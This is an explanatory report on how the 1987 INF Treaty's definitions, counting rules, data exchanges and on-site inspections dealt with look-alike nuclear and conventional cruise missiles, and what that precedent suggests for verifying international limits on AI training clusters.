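# Verifying dual-capable missiles under the INF Treaty and what it implies for checking AI computing clusters

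## What was the problem, and why is it compared with AI chips?

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. Arms control negotiators at the time had to account for missiles that could look identical but carry different warheads, some nuclear and some ordinary explosive. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Two halls full of the same computer chips can look the same to a visitor even if one is running a weather model and the other is training an AI system more capable than any that exists. A rule against the dangerous item needs some way to deal with the harmless one that looks like it. Writers on AI agreements have therefore looked to nuclear arms control for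 precedents, and some of them to the INF Treaty in particular.

### Cruise missiles and their warheads

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft. It flies on wings with its engine running most of the way to its target, whereas a ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes an American submarine-launched model that was a little over six metres long and narrow enough for a torpedo tube. It flew at about 850 kilometres an hour, some 60 metres above the ground, and its radar echo was about as large as a seagull's. Its navigation drifted over a long flight, so at intervals a radar altimeter measured the rise and fall of the terrain, and a small computer compared the readings with a stored map and corrected the course. Its designers expected it to land within 30 to 90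 metres of its target, and in tests it had flown more than 3,000 kilometres. The same engine and guidance went into three versions: the ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM), the sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM), which ships or submarines fire, and the air-launched cruise missile (ALCM).

A conventional warhead is worth carrying only if the missile is accurate enough. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, gives the example of an early Soviet ballistic missile with an estimated accuracy of 900 metres, which would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a building the size of the Pentagon. High explosive on such a missile was close to useless. Once guidance improved, the same type of missile could usefully carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Such a type is called dual-capable. (Acton prefers "dual-use", and reserves it for types that have both warheads available.) Separate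 nuclear and conventional models that resemble each other cause much the same confusion about which warhead a missile carries.

Cruise missiles were especially hard to classify. Robert O'Neill, who edited Huisken's study, wrote in its preface that observers could not reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead by inspecting its exterior, watching test flights, or noting its launch platform. Lempert (1989), in *Cruise Missile Arms Control*, agreed about the warhead, writing that only close inspection can distinguish the nuclear variant from the conventional one.

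In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but thought they were conventional, so planners preparing for an invasion that autumn seriously underestimated the defenders' weapons, as Acton recounts. Norway and Denmark had the American Honest John rocket with conventional warheads only. *Paint the B-52s Brightly* (Parthemore and Dill, 2024) reports that their leaders feared the opposite error, that an adversary would assume the nuclear warheads were stored nearby, ready to load.

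### The Euromissile dispute

The INF Treaty grew out of a dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its ageing SS-4 and SS-5 missiles with the SS-20. The history of the talks in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) describes the new missile as mobile, accurate and easy to conceal, with a range of 5,000 kilometres and three separately aimed warheads instead of one. Huisken estimates that 200 SS-20s could cover the same targets as the roughly 600 older missiles, and that about 140 launchers were in service by the end of 1979.

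NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with its dual-track decision (the State Department history dates it a month too early). It offered to negotiate while planning to station 464 GLCMs and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe from December 1983. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. Moscow instead wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counted in the Western total. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November, and the two sides held no talks on these missiles in 1984.

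Negotiations resumed in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on a global ceiling of 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe, and the Soviet side accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate both intermediate-range missiles (1,000 to 5,500 kilometres) and shorter-range ones (500 to 1,000). The two leaders signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It entered into force the following June, and by May 1991 the parties had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

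To check compliance, each side used its national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. In a data exchange, the two sides also declared the numbers, locations and technical features of their missiles, with updates every six months. Each side could carry out a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at declared or formerly declared sites. Under portal monitoring, inspectors stayed permanently at the gates of a missile plant in each country and checked what came out.

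### Accelerators, clusters and training

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual example is the graphics processing unit (GPU) in a modern data centre. A cluster is a set of accelerators, often many thousands, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job.

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. To train a model, the cluster runs examples through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is using the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Training normally spreads one model over many accelerators, which must repeatedly exchange their corrections, so it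 depends much more on fast links than answering questions in text does.

Frontier training is the training of the most capable models. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so rules often rely on the amount of computation used to train it instead. A compute threshold is the amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk, but they base one of their example agreements on it because it gives a verifier something definite to look for.

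Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One accelerator sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a good data-centre GPU of 2023 managed in practice, would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to reach it. That is about 69 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one accelerator in use for one hour. Ten thousand such chips would take about nine and a half months, and a hundred thousand about 29 days. The same chips could run for the same number of chip-hours on weather forecasts or on answering questions, and the building's inventory would be identical.

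Workload classification is the attempt to infer what kind of job a cluster is running, using measurements such as power draw or network traffic. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when the cluster's owner is a well-resourced state trying to deceive.

### Why chips invite the comparison

Chips appeal to people who think about arms control because they are physical objects, whereas algorithms can't be counted and data can be copied easily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds structural parallels between advanced AI chips and nuclear material: both have civilian and military uses, need heavy investment, come in countable quantities and pass through a supply chain with few producers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds parallels in verification, since an AI treaty would probably also have to bind companies as well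 as governments, protect secrets, withstand determined cheating by rich states, and track dual-use items across whole countries. Baker also saw less political will than for nuclear arms control, because governments in 2023 gave AI security a fairly low priority and would have tolerated less expense and intrusion.

Much of this literature compares AI chips to uranium, but the comparison fails in one respect. Inspectors can measure how far a uranium sample is enriched, whereas *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they would find no physical trace at a data centre that distinguishes permitted computation from prohibited computation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, reports the further reservations that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect, and that controlling hardware may no longer help much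 once a trained model's weights have leaked.

Dual-capable missiles look like a closer match because a missile, like a cluster, is the same object whether its use is permitted or not. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) defines distinguishability as the relative ease of telling a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, while many military drones look just like civilian models. Clusters, like these drones, are hard to distinguish. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) draws directly on the INF Treaty. It notes that inspectors counted missiles, examined serial numbers and watched the destruction, and it imagines states inspecting each other's data centres in a similar way, but it adds that the idea needs more work before anyone can judge its feasibility.

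The match is still imperfect. A warhead is a physical object that an inspector with the right access can in principle find, whereas a finished computation may leave no trace in the chips. The two cases also differ in breakout, the rapid move from permitted holdings to a banned capability. A crew needs a warhead and time to fit it to turn a conventional missile into a nuclear one. An operator can switch a cluster from inference to training with a command, but the forbidden job must then run for weeks or months before it produces a model, so inspectors have that long to detect it.

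### Four ways to handle look-alikes

Faced with items that look alike, the drafters of an agreement have four broad choices.

| Choice | With missiles | With clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the whole class | Forbid every missile of a kind, whatever it carries | Forbid clusters above a set size, or the chips for them |
| Count every item as the worst case | Treat every missile that could be nuclear as nuclear | Treat every cluster that could do frontier training as if it did |
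| Require a visible difference | Give the permitted version features that show it cannot do the forbidden job | Build permitted clusters with links too slow for large training runs |
| Inspect the contents | Open the missile, or measure what is inside | Check what the chips are computing or have computed |

With a class ban or a worst-case count, the inspector does not need to look inside. However, a class ban makes the owner give up harmless items, and a worst-case count uses up part of the owner's allowance on them. Relying on a visible difference requires the manufacturer to build that difference in. Inspecting the contents leaves the owner the most freedom but exposes the most secrets.

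Cold War negotiators tried several of these before 1987. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979 (SALT II), which the US Senate never approved, relied on worst-case counting. Under its type rule, once a side had tested a missile type with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, even if the missile inside carried a single warhead. SALT II also had a counting rule, which assigns each item an agreed number instead of establishing what it holds. A bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as one toward a ceiling of 1,320, whether it carried five of them or twenty.

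For aircraft, the same treaty required "functionally related observable differences", features visible to satellites that showed a plane could not perform the restricted mission. The Soviet Union was to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six months, because they shared an airframe with a heavy bomber. The START I treaty of 1991 extended the idea. Parthemore and Dill quote its implementing documents on details as small as the wing fittings and antennas that distinguished one category of B-52 from another.

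Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles proved too hard to tell apart for SALT II to treat them differently. American negotiators had wanted to exempt conventional cruise missiles from the treaty's limits. According to Huisken, US officials came to fear that Soviet medium bombers might then carry nuclear missiles disguised as conventional ones, and in December 1978 the United States accepted the Soviet demand that the limits cover all cruise missiles, whatever their warhead.

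The INF Treaty took the same approach and extended it to a ban on a whole class of missiles. Its inspectors never sorted nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. The treaty text published by the State Department defines a GLCM as a ground-launched cruise missile that is "a weapon-delivery vehicle", without specifying the weapon. Inspectors did face a different look-alike problem, which may be why people assume they sorted nuclear missiles from conventional ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 as externally identical missiles that differed in their warheads. Both were nuclear ballistic missiles, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The treaty's narrower concern was a rocket stage that looked similar in both. The superpowers faced the problem of telling nuclear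 cruise missiles from conventional ones at sea, with the US Navy's Tomahawk, but the INF Treaty did not apply to missiles launched from ships.

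## How did the INF Treaty avoid having to identify warheads?

In the text published by the U.S. State Department, the INF Treaty bans any ground-launched missile that delivers a weapon and has a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. An inspector could establish all of this without learning what kind of warhead the missile carried. The word "nuclear" is in the treaty's familiar name, but it is not in the articles that define the banned missiles or in the formal title, which mentions only the two sides' "Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles". Article VII adds rules that settle doubtful cases in advance, mostly by classifying every missile of a type by what one of them has done.

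### One missile under the rules

Suppose that in 1990 one of the parties builds a new cruise missile with a high-explosive warhead and fires it from a truck. It flies 900 kilometres before its fuel runs out. The owner insists, truthfully, that no nuclear warhead exists for it.

Article II defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. To count as a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM), it must also be "a weapon-delivery vehicle". A cruise missile armed with high explosive meets both conditions, because high explosive is a weapon. The payload matters only for the second condition, and only in whether it is a weapon. A pilotless aircraft that carried only cameras would be legal at any range.

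Under the type rule in Article VII.1, once a party has flight-tested or deployed a cruise missile for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counts as a weapon-delivery vehicle. Relabelling the missile as a camera platform would therefore not exempt it from the ban. If the owner built fifty more with cameras, the ban would cover those too.

The next step is to determine the missile's range. For a new ballistic missile, Article VII.4 uses the greatest distance to which the owner has tested it. For a new cruise missile, it uses the distance the missile could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along its path over the Earth's surface. The stricter rule makes sense because a cruise missile can turn, circle or come down early, so an owner could easily keep every test short. If the missile in the example had flown only 450 kilometres and landed with half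 its fuel, its range would still be 900 kilometres, which is within the treaty's shorter-range band.

Article VII.2 applies a missile's range classification to every missile of its type. Without this rule, the warhead could still have mattered, because its weight affects how far the missile flies. Suppose a type has a heavy conventional version that flies 450 kilometres and a lighter nuclear version that flies 600. The first is below the treaty's minimum range, but the second is a shorter-range missile, so the rule bans both.

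Article VI bans each side from producing, flight-testing or launching a shorter-range missile. The owner in the example therefore broke the treaty by building the missile and again by flying it.

The truck is illegal too. Article II counts any mobile land-based mechanism for launching a GLCM as a GLCM launcher. Under Article VII.7, if a party has tested one launcher for firing GLCMs, all launchers of that type count as tested for firing them. Under Article VII.8, if one truck has ever held or fired this missile, all trucks of the same type count as its launchers, including new trucks that have never carried a missile.

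The owner might then take the missiles apart and store the warheads elsewhere. Article VII.10(c) makes this pointless, because the airframe of a GLCM counts as a complete missile. (For ballistic missiles that come apart into stages, the longest stage counts as one.)

The owner's last defence would be that the missile is meant for submarines. Navies often test such missiles from land, and Article VII.11 allows this under certain conditions. The missile must not be one for ground-based use, and it must be launched at a test site from a fixed launcher that is used only for tests and that observers can distinguish from a GLCM launcher. A truck does not qualify because it is mobile. If the owner had fired a genuine naval missile from a proper test stand, the 900-kilometre flight would have been lawful whether the missile was a nuclear or a conventional type.

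Much depends on the word "type", which Article II does not define. Article III lists the missiles that existed in 1987 by name, so nobody could dispute their types. A country with a new missile could more easily argue that a missile in its warehouse was a different type from the one it had flown.

### Counting and destroying without looking inside

For a time the treaty did limit numbers of warheads, but inspectors did not have to count them. The two sides had three years to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and Article IV set ceilings to be met after 29 months. By then each side could keep deployed missiles "considered by the Parties to carry" no more than 180 warheads, and no more than 200 when stored missiles were included. Each missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads that the treaty's data annex gave for its type, so an SS-20 counted as three and an American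 GLCM as one.

Destroying the missiles did not require anyone to identify a nuclear device either. Staples (1988) circulated *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, a history of the talks that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had written for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to this history, the two sides agreed in September 1987 that the owner would remove the nuclear device and guidance equipment from each missile's front section, then destroy what was left. American negotiators wanted to concentrate on the missiles, partly because they foresaw "serious verification difficulties" in proving that a nuclear device had been eliminated. Soviet negotiators reopened the matter that autumn, arguing that the American warheads had to be eliminated too, but settled on the September terms in October.

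The treaty was limited because it removed only the means of delivering the warheads from the ground, and each side kept the nuclear devices.

### The notes of May 1988

The phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle" left open what counts as a weapon. A lawyer might later have argued that a device for burning out a radar with microwaves was not a weapon in the sense the drafters meant in 1987. The two governments closed this gap in an exchange of diplomatic notes on 12 May 1988, five months after the signing.

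The American note, signed by the negotiator Max Kampelman, defines a weapon as any warhead, mechanism or device that, "when directed against any target, is designed to damage or destroy it". The note covers missiles in the treaty's range band that a party has tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon", so it includes missiles that do their damage by ramming the target. It applies to both current and future technologies. It excludes vehicles that deliver no weapon and ballistic missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface, which Article VII.3 had already exempted. The Soviet reply quoted the whole note and stated that Moscow was "in full accord" with it.

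The State Department's history attributes the additional documents of that spring to concerns senators raised in the ratification hearings and to problems in technical talks with the Soviet side. It does not list the individual concerns, but the emphasis on future technologies fits a grievance senators already had about an earlier treaty. Ericson (1988), in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, complained that the Senate had rushed its 1972 hearings on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and paid little attention to whether that treaty allowed later developments such as the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme.

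Senators were determined to settle the treaty's meaning this time. Papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)* show that on 30 November 1987, before the signing, Senator Claiborne Pell asked Secretary of State George Shultz for a legal analysis of every obligation in the treaty, based on the full negotiating record. They also include a list of principles from Senator Sam Nunn, dated 15 December, which required that the administration's testimony be authoritative and that the Senate approve any later change in the treaty's meaning. Maynard Glitman, who led the American INF delegation from 1985 to 1988, recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), an oral history of American diplomacy, that he had to hand over his transcripts. A senator who had worked through them later told him he understood why Glitman had insisted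 on a particular Russian word.

Testimony to the Senate could bind an American president but not Moscow. Ericson recounts that during the SALT II hearings in 1979, the Foreign Relations Committee's staff thought Soviet silence would amount to consent to the Senate's reservations. A group of Yale professors disagreed and advised senators to demand explicit agreement, and the committee took their advice. The INF notes gave the Senate explicit Soviet agreement. The Senate's resolution of ratification also required the President to get Soviet confirmation that the notes had the same force as the treaty, and the two governments exchanged this confirmation on 28 and 29 May, days before the treaty took effect.

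### How conventional missiles came under the ban

The notes confirmed the two sides' 1987 decision to include conventional cruise missiles in the ban. Washington had reason to decide otherwise, because NATO had insisted since 1979 that no agreement on intermediate-range missiles should weaken its conventional defences. Banning conventional cruise missiles would weaken them, at least on paper.

The Soviet side put the wider ban into a draft treaty on 27 April 1987. According to Staples's overview, the draft's definition "omitted any distinction between nuclear and conventional" and so applied to every ground-launched missile in the range band. The overview singles this out as a feature of the Soviet text, which suggests that the American draft of 4 March had kept a distinction. After Gorbachev agreed in July to give up both classes of missile, the American side had to turn its draft for a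 partial reduction into one for a total ban.

The US government decided how to treat conventional missiles while it was rewriting that draft. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *The President (09/10/1987-10/31/1987)* (2025), a folder from the files of the national security adviser Frank Carlucci, contains a top-secret White House paper of 10 September listing the decisions needed before a new text could go to the Soviet side. One was to ban all armed GLCMs with ranges beyond 500 kilometres, "including those which are conventionally armed", because this was "needed for verification". According to the paper, the ban would rule out advanced conventional cruise missiles that the United States and NATO might want later. The paper also notes that the Secretary of Defense "objects strongly" and that some conservatives might complain.

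According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified government documents, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued for keeping some non-nuclear missiles in this class, but Reagan overruled him. The United States sent its revised draft to the Soviet negotiators on 14 September, and within three days the two foreign ministers announced an agreement in principle.

The White House paper does not explain why verification needed the wider ban, but the reason can be inferred. Had conventional GLCMs stayed legal, each side could have kept the factories, trucks and trained crews for them. An inspector who found a GLCM would then have had to establish which kind of warhead it carried, and the finding would have held only until somebody changed the warhead. Under a total ban, finding one airframe was enough to show a violation. Earlier in 1987, when the plan still let each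 side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators made a similar argument to their Soviet counterparts. According to Staples's overview, they said a complete ban would be simpler to monitor than a treaty that left each side some missiles.

Glitman's recollections show why a simple rule would have appealed to people in his position. He describes his team as stuck in a cycle of "nightmare, dream, nightmare, dream", in which someone would imagine a way to cheat, the others would devise a measure against it, and by the next day they had found a way around that measure. He was talking about verification in general, but an exemption for conventional warheads would have given the team another loophole to worry about.

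Verification is the documented American reason, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Moscow had already proposed the broader ban, so the United States would also have had to persuade the Soviets to accept an exemption in the last months of the talks. This is an inference from the sequence of drafts, which does not show how strongly Moscow would have resisted.

### What NATO gave up

The BGM-109G, the American GLCM named in the treaty, was a nuclear missile, so the argument over conventional GLCMs was about a weapon that NATO might have built later. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the BGM-109G's range as 2,500 kilometres and counts 309 deployed by the time of the treaty, in units of sixteen missiles on four launch vehicles.

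Critics thought a conventionally armed ground-launched missile would have been worth having. *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces' Balance*, a Los Angeles Times commentary published shortly before the signing, starts from NATO's plan for "follow-on force attack". In this account, Soviet strategy was to pin NATO's armies at the front and then send reinforcements through any gap that opened. NATO planned to delay those reinforcements by striking far behind the lines. Warsaw Pact air defences had made that very dangerous for bombers, and the airfields were themselves targets, whereas a missile on a truck could move and hide. Long-range missiles would also let a defender with a long front concentrate fire on the point of attack at once, without waiting for troops to arrive. If conventional warheads could do this job, NATO would depend less on nuclear weapons.

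The treaty allowed cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, but according to the commentary, these alternatives had drawbacks. Aircraft would be exposed on the ground, because the Soviet Union could build ballistic missiles with ranges just below the treaty's lower limit. From its side of the border, these could reach all of West Germany and most of Belgium and the Netherlands. Surface ships were also vulnerable. Submarines were safer, but a conventional campaign would need thousands of missiles, and firing them from submarines would cost too much.

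Defenders of the treaty thought the loss was acceptable. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, told the Senate Armed Services Committee early in 1988 that he could "still do the mission assigned to me in Europe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty*. He granted that the treaty carried risks but thought they could be avoided with proper attention. His predecessor, General Bernard Rogers, called the treaty wrong but warned that rejecting it at that stage could be disastrous for the alliance. The Heritage Foundation's *More Tasks for U.S. Cruise Missiles* (1988) was more hopeful than the newspaper commentary had been about conventional cruise missiles fired from ships and aircraft. It expected them to destroy targets such as bridges and industrial plants, and suggested that the treaty might oblige the United States to deploy better ones to strengthen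 NATO.

The exchange of forces also strongly favoured NATO. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive. Even by the critical commentary's figures, the treaty would trade fewer than 500 Western warheads for more than 2,000 Soviet ones. Its objection was that Moscow gave up a small part of its nuclear arsenal in return for a lasting restriction on NATO's conventional forces.

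Neither side in this debate could prove its case about ships and aircraft, because the answer depended on how a war in central Europe would go and what the missiles would cost. That war scenario no longer applied after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991.

The critics proposed different remedies, and only some would have required identifying warheads. Weinberger wanted to ban the nuclear missiles in a class but keep the non-nuclear ones, so someone would have had to tell the two apart. The commentary proposed banning only ballistic missiles, for perhaps ten years, because their speed made them the real danger in a surprise attack. Like the treaty, that rule would have needed no warhead checks, since all cruise missiles would have been legal. But it would have left the American nuclear GLCMs in Europe and allowed the Soviet Union to deploy its own.

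### The same airframe at sea

The Soviet ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) was the RK-55, known in the West as the SSC-X-4. It was the land-based version of the SS-N-21, a submarine-launched cruise missile. The Soviet Union had tested the RK-55 but never deployed it, and Article X gave the country six months to destroy every one. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* calls the American GLCM, the BGM-109G, a Tomahawk, and the US Navy's Tomahawk was the same missile adapted for ships and submarines. The treaty banned both countries' truck-launched versions but allowed the sea-launched versions to carry either kind of warhead.

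Because the drafters ignored warheads, much depended on the launcher. Critics noticed this weakness before the signing. A commentary in the *Los Angeles Times* called the treaty "intrinsically unverifiable" because the Soviet Union could stockpile ground-launched cruise missiles "under the guise of sea-launched cruise missiles", which it could easily fire from land.

The treaty met part of this objection. Its launcher rules banned any type of truck that had held or fired a GLCM, and crews could not lawfully practise with one. The two sides had also agreed in July 1987 not to convert the banned missiles to other uses. Gorbachev had specifically objected to turning GLCMs into SLCMs, and the United States conceded the point in its proposal of 28 July. It therefore could not move its BGM-109Gs from Europe onto ships, though it could still build new Tomahawks for the navy.

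The treaty gave less protection in the other direction, against a state moving naval missiles to land. A state with naval cruise missiles already had the airframes, engines and guidance, and the test-stand exception even let it flight-test them from land. It still needed a mobile launcher and a trained crew, but those are easier to hide than a missile programme. The exception later became part of the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

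Calling the whole treaty unverifiable is still an overstatement. Hidden naval missiles could not replace a deployed force until someone built launcher trucks for them. If the other side had found even one of those trucks carrying a missile, that would have proved a violation, whatever the warhead.

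## What did the data exchanges and inspections check?

Each side had to know where the other kept its legal missiles and trucks before it could recognise illegal ones. The two governments therefore exchanged lists of their missiles and sites when they signed the INF Treaty, and from July 1988 inspectors compared these lists with what they found on the ground. The inspections were a good check on the lists' accuracy but a poor one on their completeness, because inspectors could visit only the listed places.

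### The Memorandum of Understanding

The treaty's Memorandum of Understanding, as published by the U.S. State Department, catalogues each side's missiles in the banned ranges as of 1 November 1987, site by site, along with their launchers and support equipment. For Greenham Common, a Royal Air Force base west of London, it lists 101 GLCMs, 29 launchers and coordinates precise to about 30 metres. Site diagrams show the boundaries within which inspectors could search. Other tables, with photographs, give the dimensions and weight of each type. The American GLCM was 6.40 metres long and weighed 1.47 tonnes with its fuel. By signing the Memorandum, each government vouched only for its own data.

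Article VIII made the catalogue useful to satellite analysts as well as inspectors. Until it was destroyed, every missile had to be in a declared area, at a declared facility or in transit between them, with each journey limited to 25 days. A missile photographed anywhere else was evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew how many missiles its owner had.

Both sides had to replace the 1987 figures with new ones when the treaty took effect, and then report changes every six months. Between these reports, they sent shorter messages. A government gave 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles or closed a base. It also reported a missile's route within 48 hours of the end of the journey, including the missile's position on at least every fourth day. These messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communications offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments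 had agreed in September 1987 to set up. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history, counts more than three dozen standard message formats.

The catalogue contained mistakes, and the two sides corrected some of them on 21 May 1988, before any inspector had travelled. The United States added six missiles to its intermediate-range total and moved the listed location of a Maryland factory about 30 kilometres south. The Soviet Union corrected the coordinates of two launcher plants. Both sides agreed to shorten the listed length of the SS-23's rocket stage from 5.17 to 4.56 metres. The listed dimensions mattered because they determined which containers an inspector could look into.

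### Four kinds of visit

On 15 January 1988, President Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency, which would inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. According to Harahan, planners had considered giving the job to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but it had only 188 employees, so they recommended the Defense Department. Early estimates were that the work would require up to 400 people and cost more than $120 million a year. The first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been an attaché in Moscow. His teams rehearsed at the American missile sites that spring. On the Soviet side, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow handled both the messages and the inspections.

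The first inspections, known as baseline inspections, ran from 1 July to 29 August 1988 to confirm the numbers each side had declared for 1 June, the day the treaty took effect. According to the chapters of Harahan's history that FAS has put online, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31. Transporting the American teams took 85 military flights in 60 days, according to another FAS page.

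One team from each side also checked the figures in the technical tables. The American team, led by the naval officer John Williams, went to six Soviet elimination sites, picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment from each system at random, and measured them. The host had to offer at least eight to twelve of each item, which made it harder to present a specially built sample. This rule came from the Agreed Minute, which the negotiators signed on 12 May 1988 as a supplement to the treaty. Every American team then used Williams's measurements as its standard.

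Elimination inspections continued until May 1991. Before workers started on a GLCM, an inspector confirmed its type, if necessary by looking into the launch canister from both ends. The owner could remove the nuclear device from the nose beforehand. The workers then cut the airframe in half lengthwise, severed the wings and tail, and crushed the nose. They had to cut the wings and tail at points other than the assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the parts back together. A representative of each side signed to confirm the result. The treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by firing them, and keep up to 15 as disabled exhibits. An SS-20 and a Pershing II went to the Smithsonian's air and space museum.

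Closeout inspections checked that a base or factory had stopped its missile work. The other side had 60 days after the scheduled closing date to inspect, and the site counted as closed even if nobody came. FAS quotes a Prague newspaper's account of American inspectors going through barracks at Hranice, Czechoslovakia, that the Czechoslovak army had already taken over from a Soviet missile unit. On 3 July 1988 a Soviet team inspected the San Diego plant that had built launchers for the American GLCM. Two weeks later an American team inspected the Sverdlovsk plant that had built launchers for the GLCM's Soviet counterpart, the SSC-X-4.

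Short-notice inspections were the lasting check. At a working base the inspectors counted what was there, and at a closed one they looked for signs that the missiles had come back. Each side had 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five:

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185 visits in 13 years.

Both sides used all 60 of their visits in the first three years, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another chapter of the history. If inspectors chose at random from the roughly 130 Soviet sites on the list, each site had about a 15 per cent chance of a visit in an early year and an 8 per cent chance in a late one. The Soviet Union had the same quota for only 31 American sites, so its inspectors could visit about four times the share of sites. Either side could do better than chance by sending inspectors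 to sites that looked questionable in satellite pictures.

A fifth kind of inspection, permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country, dealt with ballistic missiles that looked alike.

### A visit to a cruise missile base

Soviet inspectors made a short-notice visit to RAF Molesworth, the second American GLCM base in Britain, from 31 October to 2 November 1988. A minister gave these dates to the British Parliament, as recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1989 vol 146 c671W* (1989). He did not describe the visit hour by hour, but the treaty's inspection protocol set out the required procedure.

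At least 16 hours before landing, Moscow had to send the arrival time, the airport and the inspectors' names. It also gave the time at which the team would name the base it wanted to inspect, but did not name the base. British defence papers about a later visit, in Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-13 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023), show that officials knew a team would land at RAF Alconbury and might inspect Greenham Common, Molesworth or both. Withholding the name concealed little in Britain, which had only those two bases. It was far more useful in the Soviet Union, where the list of sites was much longer.

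An inspection team had at most ten members, at least two of whom spoke the hosts' language. American escorts met them at the airport and checked that their equipment could do only what the inspection required. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the base to be inspected. The Americans then had one hour to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving it, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The nine-hour limit was demanding enough that the Pentagon rehearsed meeting it in front of reporters, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* describes.

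These rules gave an owner at least 20 hours' warning of an inspection. An owner with an illegal missile at a declared site could have used that time to drive it away. But the owner would not yet have known which site inspectors would visit, so it would have had to clear every site where it was hiding something, possibly while satellites were overhead.

At the gate the commander had an hour to brief the team, state how many missiles and launchers were present, and hand over a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors then had 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed. They could split into pairs, patrol the fence, stand at the exits and check any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

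Inspectors could look inside a container or building only if it was large enough to hold one of the smallest items that counted. The Agreed Minute specified these items, which at American sites were the GLCM and the second stage of the Pershing II, 2.47 metres long and about a metre across. A crate five metres long and half a metre wide, for example, would be too short for the GLCM and too narrow for the Pershing stage, so inspectors could only measure its outside. They could enter a garage because it could hold either item.

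Inspectors could examine a missile-sized container more closely if the Americans declared that it held no missile. They could then weigh it or look inside. When a canister was declared to hold a GLCM, they could only look at it from outside and measure it, to make sure that there was no room for a second missile. A declared missile was already in the count and due for destruction, whatever warhead it carried, so the main concern was an undeclared missile in a container that supposedly held something else.

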